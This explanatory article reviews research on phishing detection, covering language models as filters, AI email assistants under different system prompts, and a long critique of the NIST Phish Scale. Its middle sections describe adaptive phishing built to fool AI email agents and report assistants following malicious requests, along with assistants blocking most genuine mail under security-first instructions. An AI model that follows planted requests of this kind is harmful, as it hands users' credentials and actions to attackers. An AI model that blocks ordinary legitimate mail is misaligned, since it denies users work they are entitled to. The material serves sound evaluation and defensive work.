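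Language models write persuasively whatever the purpose. Phishing written by models scored higher than phishing written by people, but for most pairs the increase was larger in genuine email. The median score for liking paired with itself, for example, rose by 0.70 in phishing and 0.81 in genuine email. A model asked for a meeting reminder will often make it warm and appreciative, so a detector that treats warmth as a warning sign has trouble telling the reminder from a scam.

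Filtering could become harder even if criminals changed nothing. As more office workers use models to write ordinary email, genuine messages move towards the style that once helped to identify phishing.

### A 97% detection rate and 18 genuine emails

General-purpose language models can also act as filters. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. They counted a score above 50% as a detection. Claude caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails, or 97.25%, and flagged none of the genuine ones.

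GPT-4o did much worse on the same emails. It caught about a quarter of the phishing and wrongly flagged two genuine emails. Lowering the threshold would not have helped much, because GPT-4o gave the genuine emails a mean suspicion score of 22 and the phishing emails written by Claude a mean of 24. Two leading models of the same year can therefore differ widely in how well they detect phishing.

Claude missed ten phishing emails, all of them among the 53 everyday ones that the researchers had expected to be easy to detect. Some of those 53 came from a 2007 collection. Claude caught every phishing email written by a model or a human expert. However, 301 of the 363 phishing emails came from the researchers' own tool, which used the same prompt template throughout, so the test covers much less variety than its size suggests.

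The claim of no false positives is weaker still. Both the preprint and the journal version give the number of genuine emails as 18, all from the researchers' own inboxes. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of genuine emails, the probability that it makes no mistake in 18 independent tries is (1 − *p*)^18. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a clean result is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 0.153

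The one-sided 95% upper bound on Claude's false-positive rate is thus about 15%. The true rate may be far lower, but 18 emails are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 genuine emails without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Differences in false-positive rate matter because most email is genuine. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 incoming emails are phishing. A filter with Claude's detection rate catches about 97 of them. If it also flags 15.3% of genuine emails, it holds back about 1,500 genuine messages, and only 6% of what it flags is phishing. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would hold back about ten genuine messages, and roughly 90% of what it flags would be phishing.

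Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance prevents general claims about sorting email, and say they mainly wanted to measure phishing detection. That aim is reasonable, but the abstract still reports "zero false positives" alongside the detection rate.

An earlier test by the same team, with five models and 20 emails, only five of them genuine, is another reason for caution. The models caught more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its purpose. The paper's introduction says this did not increase false positives, but its results section reports extensive false positives for one of the models, Mistral.

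### Assistants that act on email

Some AI assistants now read a person's inbox and draft replies or open links. If an assistant mistakes a phishing email for a legitimate one, it may click the link or give away a password without the user ever seeing the message. The company that deploys the assistant usually sets its role and priorities in standing instructions called a system prompt.

To measure how much these instructions matter, Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models with ten sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. For each email, the model had to decide whether to go ahead with the link or block it. These are averages over the 11 models for four of the sets:

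| Instructions | Phishing let through | Genuine emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The most extreme case was GPT-4o-mini, which let through under 1% of phishing with the security-first instructions and 97% with the efficiency-first ones. The security-first instructions weren't workable, because with them the model also blocked about 83% of genuine emails. Still, two companies could buy the same model and get very different protection because one had asked for a quick and helpful assistant.

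Litvak then gave the models more specific instructions to check whether the sender's domain matched the link's. GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of genuine emails. But 98.4% of the genuine emails in the test had matching domains. Real colleagues often send links to shared documents or meeting services on other domains. On 100 additional genuine emails with such links, the model blocked 72%.

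The specific instructions also failed against phishing emails whose domains matched, which was the condition the instructions set. GPT-4o-mini detected 30% of these 73 emails, compared with 99% of the rest. Averaged over all the models, the detection rate for the 73 emails was 43% with the specific instructions and 81% with minimal ones. The models could notice other problems, but the specific instructions led most of them to treat matching domains as proof that an email was genuine.

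Telling the models that a match could be misleading helped them detect more of the 73 emails, but they differed widely in how much genuine email they blocked. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate rose to 77%, and it blocked 8% of genuine email. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 96% but blocked 68% of genuine email, which no office would tolerate. Litvak argues that better instructions can help only to a point, because the text of an email does not reveal who controls a domain or what is on the page behind a link. An assistant needs the same outside information as an ordinary filter, from tools such as records of a domain's age, lists of known threats or a sandbox.

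### Phishing that adapts to the assistant

Litvak's emails stayed the same whatever the models did, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) compared six assistants on old phishing emails from public collections and on new ones that an automated system had improved using each assistant's responses. The assistants could report, archive or ignore an email, unsubscribe, reply, follow up, click a link or provide information.

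On the old emails, all six had perfect results: they detected every phishing email and carried out none of the requests. The results for phishing adapted to each assistant were very different:

| Assistant | Phishing detected | Malicious requests followed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17% | 58% |
| Grok-4.20 | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 100% | 0% |
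| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 100% | 0% |

Each row covers only 11 or 12 phishing emails, so differences of a few emails mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be chance. The results also depend on which model's responses were used to adapt the emails. Gemini withstood the emails adapted to it, but it detected only 64% of those adapted to Qwen and followed two of 11 requests. Claude-Sonnet-5 followed no requests in any of the six sets, which total about 70 emails. By the same calculation as for the 18 genuine emails, its true rate of following requests in emails like these could still be as high as about 4%.

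Tan and colleagues also tested nine other assistants on emails that the system had not adapted to any of them. Four assistants each detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and followed more than 45% of the requests. The other five each detected at least 91% and followed at most one request.

The detection rates can overstate how well assistants recognise phishing, because archiving or ignoring a phishing email counts as detecting it. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 100% on 11 phishing emails, but it also reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from all nine genuine emails in the same batch. An assistant may have good reason to archive a routine project update, so archiving a phishing email doesn't prove that it recognised the phishing. The share of requests followed is a better measure of danger, although it only shows what an assistant chose to do or wrote in a draft, since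 the test did not carry out the actions.

### Separate scores for software and people

One difficulty score is not enough, because the same emails can be hard for many people and one model but easy for another model. The most direct evidence comes from the 51 model-written emails in the experiment with volunteers. More than half of the people who were sent them clicked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all 51, while GPT-4o flagged about eight.

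An email's score against software can also go out of date without the email becoming any easier for a person to recognise as phishing. A company can change an assistant's instructions in a minute, and a filter can start blocking an email as soon as someone reports its link. A filter result should therefore include the system, its settings and the date, just as a difficulty grade for people includes its audience.

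To estimate the risk from an email, one needs both numbers:

share of sent emails that succeed = share that pass the filter × share of delivered emails that fool the reader

Suppose 1% of the copies of one email pass the filter, and the email fools half of the people who receive it. For a second email, half of the copies pass and 1% of recipients are fooled. Each email fools 0.5% of the people targeted, but the organisation is relying on its filter to stop the first and on its staff to stop the second. If the filter failed, the first email would fool half of the staff, while the second would fool 1%.

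## How does the NIST Phish Scale turn an email into a difficulty grade?

The Phish Scale assigns an email to one of three categories for its number of cues and one of three for its premise alignment, which is how well the story fits the recipients' work. A table then combines the two categories into a grade of very difficult, moderately difficult or least difficult.

Steves and colleagues published the first version of the scale in 2019 and a revised one in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2020. They wanted to explain click rates and to let organisations grade the real phishing they receive, so that they can train staff on it. In the 2019 version, the rater judged the fit as high, medium or low. By the time of NIST's 2020 news release, the rater scored five separate elements instead. Barrientos, Jacobs and Dawkins (2021) then worked on making the scale less ambiguous and subjective, and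 Dawkins and Jacobs published the user guide in 2023. It is still the current guide, according to NIST's *Phishing* web page, last updated in July 2026. Academic use is free under a licence agreement, but companies need a commercial licence.

### Counting the cues

The rater starts by looking for 23 cues, which Dawkins and Jacobs sort into five types.

| Type | Cues |
|---|---|
| Errors | Spelling and grammar mistakes; inconsistencies, such as a signature that does not match the sender |
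| Technical indicators | Attachments; a display name that does not fit the sender's address; link text that hides the real address; a domain that resembles a familiar one |
| Visual presentation | Missing branding; imitated or outdated branding; unprofessional design; security symbols such as a padlock |
| Language and content | Legal text or disclaimers; irrelevant detail; requests for sensitive information; urgency; threats; a generic greeting or none; missing details about the signer |
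| Common tactics | Appeals to help others; offers that are too good to be true; something special for this recipient only; limited-time offers; imitation of a work or business process; a sender who poses as a friend, colleague, boss or other authority |

The rater counts every instance of a cue, so three spelling errors and two grammar errors add five to the total. One feature can also count as two cues. In an example from Dawkins and Jacobs, a link's visible text misspells NIST's web address, but the link leads to another government site. The rater counts it once as a spelling error and once as a hidden link.

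| Total cues | Category |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | Few |
| 9–14 | Some |
| 15 or more | Many |

Few cues should make an email harder to detect, because the reader has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.

The scoring rules are inconsistent in places. The guide's worksheet turns the 23 cues into 27 questions. Nine of these have yes-or-no answers, so each adds at most one point, even though the rater is supposed to count every instance. Other cues can score twice because the worksheet splits them across questions. For example, an email with no greeting and no personalisation gets two points, although both belong to the cue "generic greeting". According to the main text, the rater should count potentially dangerous attachments, but according to an appendix, any attachment counts, even an image.

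Such details matter most when a score is near a threshold. The fake invoice that NIST sent its staff ended with a name but no contact details. Steves and colleagues did not count this as missing signer details, although their own criterion mentions contact information. Their total was eight, and nine would have moved the email from Few to Some, but the grade would have been "very difficult" either way because the story fitted the audience so well.

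*Peering into the Phish Bowl* (Neil, Dawkins and colleagues, 2023) used the scale to count the cues in 59 real phishing emails that three American colleges and universities had published as warnings. The emails averaged 12.8 cues, well inside the Some category. Spelling and grammar mistakes made up 204 of the 754 cue instances, or 27%. Two cues, appeals to help others and offers that are too good to be true, did not occur.

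Of the 59 emails, 54 imitated a work process and 51 had a sender posing as someone trustworthy. These two cues therefore add a point each to almost every email and do little to distinguish between them. Neil and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is also one-sided, because it contains only phishing that somebody recognised and reported. Phishing that nobody reports may well have fewer cues.

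### Scoring the premise

The second part of the scale, premise alignment, has five elements. The rater scores each one 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, where 0 means the element does not apply to this audience at all and 8 means it applies extremely well.

1. **Imitates a workplace process.** An email about a missed chat message scores high if staff normally get such notices by email, and low if they get them in an app.
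2. **Is relevant to the audience's work.** A missed payment scores high for a finance department. A sender's address at the organisation's own domain also raises the score, as does a familiar executive's name on a private account.
3. **Fits other events, inside or outside the workplace.** A Valentine's card scores high in mid-February, and an invitation to a winter party scores low in the middle of summer.
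4. **Makes people worry about not clicking.** A possible leak of health records scores higher than a missed message.
5. **Has been the subject of training or warnings.** The more the audience has learned that would help it recognise the email, the higher the score.

The first four elements make an email harder to detect and the fifth makes it easier, so the rater subtracts the fifth:

premise alignment = element 1 + element 2 + element 3 + element 4 − element 5

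The result ranges from −8, for an irrelevant story and a well-trained audience, to 32, for a perfectly fitting story and an untrained audience.

| Rating | Premise alignment |
|---|---|
| 10 or less | Weak |
| 11–17 | Medium |
| 18 or more | Strong |

In their slides for training managers, Dawkins and Jacobs work through an email with scores of 8, 4, 6 and 2 for the first four elements and 4 for training. The first four scores add up to 20, and subtracting the training score gives a rating of 16, which is Medium. The same email would be Strong for an audience with no training.

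The scores are all even, so the rating is too, and Medium covers only 12, 14 and 16. That is a narrow band for a judgement with this many parts, and small disagreements between raters can cross it. Suppose one rater scores the first four elements 2, 4, 4 and 2, a second rater goes one step higher on each, with 4, 6, 6 and 4, and both subtract 2 for training. The first rater's rating is 10, which is Weak alignment, and the second's is 18, which is Strong.

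The training element can be read in two ways. Its scoring criterion concerns targeted training that would help people see through an email's particular story. But Dawkins and Jacobs also write that the score should be high wherever an organisation has long had a robust awareness programme. On that broader reading, a well-established programme could take up to eight points off every email's rating, which is enough to lower a rating from 18 to 10, skipping Medium.

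The narrower reading seems safer. Steves and colleagues point out that click rates at NIST rose sharply for highly relevant emails despite years of training, and the guide warns that people struggle to apply what they have learned to a new situation. A rater who gives full marks for a general annual course will probably underrate the difficulty of a new kind of phishing email.

### From two categories to one grade

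The rater now combines the two categories. Each cell in this table is a detection difficulty grade:

| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few cues** | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| **Some cues** | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| **Many cues** | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

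Steves and colleagues gave alignment more influence than cues because NIST's surveys had shown that people's work affects which cues they notice. An email can get the lowest grade only if its alignment is Weak, however many cues it contains. The researchers also avoided calling any grade "easy", since almost every story will fit a few recipients, and those people may find the email hard to recognise as phishing.

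Medium and Strong alignment give different grades only in the middle row. An email with Few or Many cues gets the same grade whether its alignment is Medium or Strong. An assessor who wants to know how well an email fits its audience should therefore ask for the alignment rating as well as the final grade.

One cell has a range instead of a single grade. Steves and colleagues were unsure how much difficulty a weakly aligned story adds when there are some cues, and they expected data to settle the question. The guide still had the range four years later and gave no rule for choosing between its ends.

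The guide does not give a click rate for any grade. Steves and colleagues expected each grade to correspond eventually to a range of click rates, but establishing those ranges requires data on recipients. Rozema and Davis (2025) have since used the scale to study training in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*.

### The same parcel notice for two audiences

Consider an invented email that poses as a delivery notice from a courier and offers free redelivery until a certain date. It has these cues:

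| Cue | Count |
|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 2 |
| Link text that hides the real address | 1 |
| Domain that resembles the courier's | 1 |
| Missing branding | 1 |
| Generic greeting | 1 |
| Missing signer details | 1 |
| Urgency | 1 |
| Limited-time offer | 1 |
| Imitated business process | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** |

Ten cues put the email in the Some category. A strict rater might count 11, because the guide's appendix extends the cue for posing as someone trustworthy to legitimate organisations, and a courier is one. The category would stay the same. (Without the two spelling errors, which a language model would hardly make, the total would be eight, or Few.)

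Suppose a company sends this email as a test to its software developers and the team that receives its goods. It is a few weeks before the holidays, so both groups expect some parcels. Both have taken a general security course that barely mentioned delivery scams.

| Element | Goods-receiving team | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imitates a workplace process | 6 | 2 |
| 2. Is relevant to their work | 8 | 2 |
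| 3. Fits other events | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Makes them worry about not clicking | 4 | 2 |
| 5. Training or warnings (subtracted) | 2 | 2 |
| **Rating** | **20** | **8** |
| **Alignment** | Strong | Weak |
| **Grade** | Very difficult | Moderately to least difficult |

The first team handles parcels, and a delivery returned to the depot could hold up somebody else's work. For a developer, the notice is at most about a personal order. The two groups' grades differ only because of elements 1, 2 and 4, since everything else is identical.

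The team's grade allows for a small scoring error. If the rater lowered one element by one step, the rating would be 18 and the alignment would still be Strong. Two such steps would lower the rating to 16, which is Medium, and the grade would drop to moderately difficult.

If the company wanted a single grade for everyone, the rater would have to compromise. Dawkins and Jacobs recommend a middling score for workplace relevance when a story closely fits only a small part of the audience. Scores of 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 would be reasonable for the two groups together and would give a rating of 12, or moderately difficult. That grade understates the risk to the team most likely to click. Grading each group separately avoids this but takes more work.

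### When a convincing feature counts as a warning

The Phish Scale defines a "cue" as a feature that may put readers on their guard or persuade them to click. Steves and colleagues chose this broad definition because the same feature can have either effect, depending on the reader. But when cues are counted, each one can only make the email rate as easier to detect.

Some features therefore push the grade in opposite directions. An email that imitates a work process gains a cue, which makes it easier to detect, but it also scores higher on element 1, which makes it harder. A sender's address at the organisation's own domain counts as domain spoofing, even if it looks perfectly genuine, but it also raises the score for workplace relevance. Threats add cues, but they also make people more worried about not clicking, which makes the email harder to detect.

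The effect on alignment is usually larger, since one element can add eight points to the rating, while one more cue seldom changes the category. Near a threshold, however, one more cue can produce an absurd grade. NIST's warning about visits to restricted websites had 14 cues, three of them threats. With its high alignment, it was graded very difficult, and 43.8% of recipients clicked. A fourth threat would have raised the count to 15, which the scale classes as "Many", and lowered the grade to moderately difficult. But another threat of disciplinary action probably wouldn't have made staff less likely to click.

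Readers' comments show the same problem. In *Engineered Persuasion*, where people judged simulated messages, 52.4% of the clearly positive or negative comments on urgency or pressure were positive. Some readers found that a deadline made a message more realistic, while others asked why the message had to be so urgent. Comments on benefits, favours and rewards were positive 75.8% of the time. These percentages may not hold in a busy inbox, but they conflict with a method that always treats urgency and attractive offers as signs of phishing. Steves and colleagues themselves consider urgency more of a lure than a red flag.

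One remedy would be to leave the common tactics out of the count and assess them only under premise alignment. This would remove most of the double counting, but it would also lower the totals, so the thresholds would need to change. Urgency and threats would still be a problem because the guide lists them under language and content.

### Equal weight for every cue

Each cue adds one point, however easy it is to miss. NIST's fake order confirmation contained a repeated word in small grey print, which Steves and colleagues describe as very difficult to notice. That error adds the same one point as a threat in bold type at the top of an email would.

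The order confirmation had 18 cues, more than any of the other six emails that Steves and colleagues graded. Six were links whose text hid the real address. Real shops also link words such as "Privacy" or "Account", so most readers would see nothing odd in them. If the rater had counted hidden links only once, the total would have been 13, and the cue category would have dropped from Many to Some. The email's alignment was Medium, so its grade would still have been moderately difficult.

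The scale is for emails that the rater already knows are phishing. A high cue count doesn't show that an email is phishing, since a genuine newsletter could easily score a dozen points for its links, disclaimers, generic greeting and special offers.

Steves and colleagues expected some form of weighting to help, but noted that it would be difficult because people notice different things. The largest test of the cues so far, *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), tried 26 cues on more than 50,000 Walmart employees. Overall, 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported the email. Preliminary results from a follow-up survey of nearly 3,000 participants suggest no difference in clicking between the five types of cue.

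If that result holds, there is little reason to weight one type more than another. Individual cues may still differ in how noticeable they are, since strong and weak cues within a type could cancel each other out. The language and content type, for example, includes both threats and disclaimers.

### Thresholds based on seven emails

The limits of 8 and 14 cues come from the seven NIST exercises in the 2019 paper. Steves and colleagues used the click rates to help set the categories, and expected to change the limits once they had a larger and more varied collection. The 2023 guide uses the same limits.

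Seven emails are too few to determine the cutoffs between Few, Some and Many precisely. The cue counts were 7, 8, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 18. The two emails with the fewest cues both had high alignment, so they would be very difficult in the Some category too. The email with 18 cues had medium alignment and would be moderately difficult as either Some or Many. Few could therefore end at any number up to ten, and Many could begin at any number from 15 upwards, without changing any email's grade.

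The parcel notice, with its ten cues, could therefore just as well count as Few. The goods-receiving team's grade would stay the same, but the developers' grade would change from a range to moderately difficult. Assessors should be cautious when grading emails near a limit, and should treat the line between eight and nine cues as a convention.

The cue table also has no row for zero, so an email without cues has no category and therefore no grade. The sensible solution is to treat it as Few. This should rarely come up, because a phishing email usually has to imitate a business process or come from someone the reader might trust, and either counts as a cue. All 59 emails that Neil and colleagues examined had at least one cue.

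### What the rater has to know

A rater can count an email's cues by reading it closely, but scoring its alignment requires knowledge of the audience. Dawkins and Jacobs write that the rater should be familiar with the recipients' work culture and responsibilities. For the parcel notice, the rater would need to know who handles deliveries, how couriers normally contact them and what training they have had. An outside consultant with only the text would have to ask the company.

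In a small trial by Dawkins and Jacobs, two of the five participants, all of whom run phishing tests, found the premise alignment items difficult or very difficult to apply, and one asked for a clearer distinction between elements 1 and 2. If a rater can't separate these two elements, the same fact about the audience may count twice. Together they can contribute up to 16 points, two short of Strong. The goods-receiving team got 14 of its points from these elements, for both essentially because it handles parcels.

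The audience's circumstances also change. Someone who has just missed a call is more likely to believe a voicemail notice. Steves and colleagues suggest that a person's context has a fairly stable part, such as their job, and a part that can change within a day. A rater can account for a holiday or a recent incident that everyone knows about, but not for each recipient's missed calls.

The rater should record the audience, the date, the cues counted and all five element scores along with the grade, so that the assessment can be checked later. Two emails can both be "very difficult" for different reasons. One may have almost no mistakes and be only moderately relevant, while the other has a dozen cues but matches the recipients' work so closely that they overlook the cues.

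## Do the grades predict behaviour, and do expert raters agree?

A difficulty grade is valid if it predicts behaviour, so that emails graded as harder to detect get more clicks from the audience the rater had in mind. It is reliable if another rater would give the same email the same grade for the same audience. Two people who graded emails by length would produce reliable grades, because they would agree almost perfectly, but the grades might not be valid, because length may have little to do with clicks. Raters who often disagree about the same emails can't all predict clicks well, so unreliable grades can hardly be valid.

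For the Phish Scale, there is some evidence of validity, though it is weaker than it first appears, and almost none about reliability.

### The exercises behind the scale

Steves and colleagues first applied the scale to seven of NIST's own exercises. Five of the emails went to one small unit, and the other two went to all roughly 5,000 staff.

| Grade | Emails and click rates |
|---|---|
| Very difficult | Safety rule 49.3%, restricted websites 43.8%, unpaid invoice 20.5% |
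| Moderately difficult | New voicemail 11.6%, order confirmation 9.1%, security token 8.7% |
| Moderately to least difficult | Valentine's e-card 11.0% |

The three "very difficult" emails had the three highest click rates. If grades and clicks were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 35. But that calculation assumes the researchers chose the grades without knowing the results. In fact, they used the click rates to help set the cue categories, and they rated the voicemail's alignment as medium partly because of what its recipients wrote in a survey afterwards. We should therefore expect the scale to fit these seven emails.

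The two large exercises add little evidence that the grades predict clicks. The Valentine's card had a lower grade than the security token alert, or at most an equal one, but more people clicked it (549 of 4,977, against 439 of 5,024). With so many recipients, that difference is very unlikely to be chance. All the evidence for a contrast between "very difficult" and "moderately difficult" therefore comes from one small unit.

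After speaking with security chiefs, Steves and colleagues also suggested rough click rates for each grade: above 20% for very difficult, 9–20% for moderately difficult and below 9% for least difficult. These ranges matched poorly with the grades managers chose in Dawkins and Jacobs's small study of training managers. All five managers' emails had click rates between 2% and 8%, which would make them all "least difficult". None of the managers had chosen that grade, and two had chosen "very difficult".

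Organisations differ too much in their staff, training and filters for one set of ranges to fit them all. At most, we can expect a grade to predict which of two emails will get more clicks from the same people.

### A test on 12,511 employees

Rozema and Davis ran the largest test of this prediction at a US financial technology firm between December 2024 and April 2025. They randomly assigned employees to lectures, lectures with exercises, or a small control group that was trained only after the study. Each person then got one simulated phishing email, chosen at random from nineteen templates that the firm's security staff had sorted into easy, medium and hard.

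| Difficulty | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5,721 | 7.0% |
| Medium | 2,279 | 8.7% |
| Hard | 4,511 | 15.0% |

This design improves on NIST's exercises in two ways. Each person got only one email, so nobody could learn from an earlier test. The emails were also assigned at random, so the people who got hard ones were no more gullible than the rest.

The click rate doubled from easy to hard emails, but Rozema and Davis report an effect size (eta-squared) of only 0.007, meaning that the difficulty label explains 0.7% of the variation between individuals. Eta-squared is always small when few people click. Even among those who got a hard email, 85% didn't click, so the best guess about any one person is "no click" whatever the label. If nobody clicked the easy emails and 22% clicked the hard ones, with equal numbers of each, the label would matter a great deal, yet eta-squared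 would be only 0.12.

To predict its total clicks, an organisation should use the click rates instead. At the rates in the table, 1,000 hard emails would get 80 more clicks than 1,000 easy ones.

However, 0.007 is too small even for these click rates. For a yes-or-no outcome:

eta-squared = Σ *w* (*p*₍group₎ − *p*)² / (*p* (1 − *p*))

Here *w* is each group's share of the emails, *p*₍group₎ is its click rate and *p* is the overall click rate. The figures in the table give about 0.015, twice the reported value.

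The most likely explanation is that the three click rates are simple averages over the three training groups, which would give the 462 people in the control group as much weight as the roughly 6,000 in each of the others. Rozema and Davis report that the gap between easy and hard emails was 9 to 10 percentage points smaller in the trained groups than in the control group. If the 8-point gap in the table is a simple average, the gap among trained staff was only about 5 points, from roughly 9% to 14%, which would fit the reported effect size. This inference from the printed figures suggests that trained staff, who made up nearly everyone in the study, clicked on hard emails about one and a half times as often as easy ones, rather than twice as often.

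### The number of emails matters more than the number of people

Rozema and Davis analysed the clicks with two standard methods, analysis of variance and logistic regression, counting each employee as a separate observation. That works for comparing types of training, which the researchers assigned person by person, but difficulty is a property of the email. If one hard template concerns a performance review that everybody is expecting, all of its recipients are more likely to click, for a reason that may be unrelated to its grade. Sending it to another thousand people would measure that template's click rate more precisely but reveal nothing about other hard emails.

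The paper's text mentions nineteen templates, but its appendix lists 18, of which eight are easy, three medium and seven hard. Treating every employee as independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap between easy and hard runs from about 7 to 9 points. Now suppose that templates with the same label vary in click rate, with a standard deviation of five points. The standard error of the gap is then:

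5 × √(1/8 + 1/7) ≈ 2.6 points

This widens the interval to between 2 and 14 points. If the real gap is 5 points, the interval includes zero.

Rozema and Davis don't give click rates for individual templates, so the actual variation is unknown. But five points is not an extreme assumption, since NIST's three "very difficult" emails ranged from 20.5% to 49.3%. The medium group is weaker still, because all three of its templates are versions of the same warning about a restricted device. A model that gave each template its own baseline click rate would have accounted for these problems.

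### Labels that do not follow NIST's table

Rozema and Davis describe their hard emails as having few cues and high alignment, and they reproduce NIST's grading table correctly. But according to their appendix, every template has between 13 and 18 cues, so none belongs in NIST's Few category. Looking up each template's cue count and alignment in NIST's table gives these grades:

| Label in the study | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult | Least difficult |
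|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Under NIST's table, only two templates rate as "very difficult", and both are labelled "easy". The only two that rate as "least difficult" are labelled "hard". Two other templates, one with a spreadsheet attached and one with a Word document, have the same number of cues and the same alignment score, but the first is labelled "easy" and the second "hard".

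The appendix also describes a scoring rule that adds a cue score to an alignment score, with higher totals meaning harder emails. This rule doesn't explain the labels either, because two templates labelled easy have the highest possible total, six, while four labelled hard total only four. The cue scores are also reversed, since templates with 15 or more cues get more points than those with 13 or 14.

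The appendix may simply contain mistakes, and the security staff may have graded the templates properly. As printed, the results show that labels chosen by experienced security staff predicted clicks, at least for these templates. But they don't show that the labels came from NIST's method, so the paper's claim to have validated the Phish Scale on a large scale goes too far.

### Agreement between raters

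Two members of the firm's security staff rated each template independently, then discussed any disagreements, with a third colleague joining when necessary. This is a sensible way to settle on one label per template, but the final labels don't show how often the raters initially disagreed. Rozema and Davis report neither the percentage of templates on which the two raters agreed nor a kappa.

Percent agreement would not be enough without kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. In NIST's table, 13 of the 18 templates are "moderately difficult", so two raters who assigned grades at random in the same proportions would agree on 55% of the templates. If the raters agreed on 80%, kappa would be only about 0.56.

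The templates also show how easily raters could disagree. Four of them have strong alignment and either 14 or 15 cues, which puts them at the boundary between Some and Many. If a second rater counted one cue more or fewer, the grade could change between "very difficult" and "moderately difficult". Two of the four are among the hard emails and would be "very difficult" with one cue fewer.

The five training managers in the study by Dawkins and Jacobs each graded a different email for a different organisation, so the study can't measure agreement. Two of them found premise alignment hard to rate and only one found counting cues difficult, which suggests that raters would disagree more about premise alignment. Four of the five considered the scale useful, but that doesn't show they would give the same email the same grade. The researchers already knew the participants, who may have judged the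 scale more favourably than strangers would.

Very few kappas have been published for Phish Scale grades. The founding paper, the study of training managers and the paper by Rozema and Davis don't report one. NIST lists only five publications on the scale itself, including the user guide and two posters, so there are few other places to look.

The closest figures on rater agreement are for the features of an email. For the *Phishing Codebook* (2024), one researcher coded a whole collection of phishing emails and a second coded 50 of them, about a tenth. Their average kappa was 0.93, with 0.96 for threatening language and 0.80 for urgency. These values are high, but the researchers deliberately chose features that are easy to see.

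Agreement on grades is probably lower. Two raters who agree that an email is urgent may still count different numbers of urgent phrases, and they must also judge how well the story fits an audience. Until someone measures this agreement, a single rater's grade is best treated as one opinion. An organisation can roughly estimate the reliability of its own grading by having two people grade the same emails separately and keeping both sets of scores.

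### Asking people to judge the emails

Researchers can ask people to judge a set of emails and calculate how often they get each one right, instead of counting clicks. Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* with emails for an invented energy company. They used ChatGPT to write matched pairs, such as a genuine and a fraudulent notice about the same payroll change, and edited the results by hand. Thirty people recruited online took a short course on recognising phishing and then sorted the emails, without being told whether their answers were right.

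Across the 146 emails that the researchers kept, participants correctly identified 74.7% of the phishing emails and 88.8% of the genuine ones. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 70 when they were wrong.

Winokur and colleagues also checked each email for six possible warning signs: links, attachments, impersonal greetings, pressure to act quickly, senders from outside the company and requests for personal details. With each additional sign, the odds that a participant would recognise a phishing email rose by about 46%, while the odds of a correct answer on a genuine email fell by about 32%. Unlike the analysis by Rozema and Davis, their model allowed for differences between individual emails.

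The result partly supports the Phish Scale's assumption that phishing with more cues is easier to detect, but the six signs cover only a fraction of NIST's 23 cues and the researchers did not rate premise alignment. The participants had also just taken a course that taught them to look for several of these signs, so the effect is probably weaker among people reading their ordinary mail.

Judgements of genuine emails make it possible to separate skill from suspicion. The usual measure is *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"):

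*d*′ = *z*(share of phishing flagged) − *z*(share of genuine email flagged)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A person who flags phishing and genuine email equally often has a *d*′ of 0, whether they flag nearly everything or nearly nothing. Overall, participants in NEST-Phish flagged 74.7% of phishing emails and 11.2% of genuine ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.9. They could clearly tell the two apart, but leaned towards trusting an email when in doubt.

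In some tests, people rate how suspicious an email seems. In *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, participants rated 40 emails on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". The researchers calculated *d*′, counting either of the two suspicious answers to a phishing email as correct. A graded answer contains more information than a click because it can distinguish an email that makes people hesitate from one they trust completely.

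*It's the deceiver and the receiver* reports a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.80 for its detection task, which means that people who did well on some emails tended to do well on others. The task therefore measures people fairly consistently, but grading depends on whether experts agree on which emails are hard, which alpha doesn't measure.

Thirty participants are also too few to measure the difficulty of a single email precisely. If 75% of them recognise it as phishing, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 87%. Because the participants knew they were looking for phishing, their error rates can't be treated as click rates.

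### Whether clicks are the right outcome

Some security vendors argue that organisations pay too much attention to clicks. Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations* recommends also tracking how many people give away their credentials and how many report the email. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes the study as an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, but that is the number of simulations the company sent in a year. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way*, the findings come from a smaller group of 648 organisations with 123,692 users, and the analysis of how behaviour changed over time uses 354,962 simulations.

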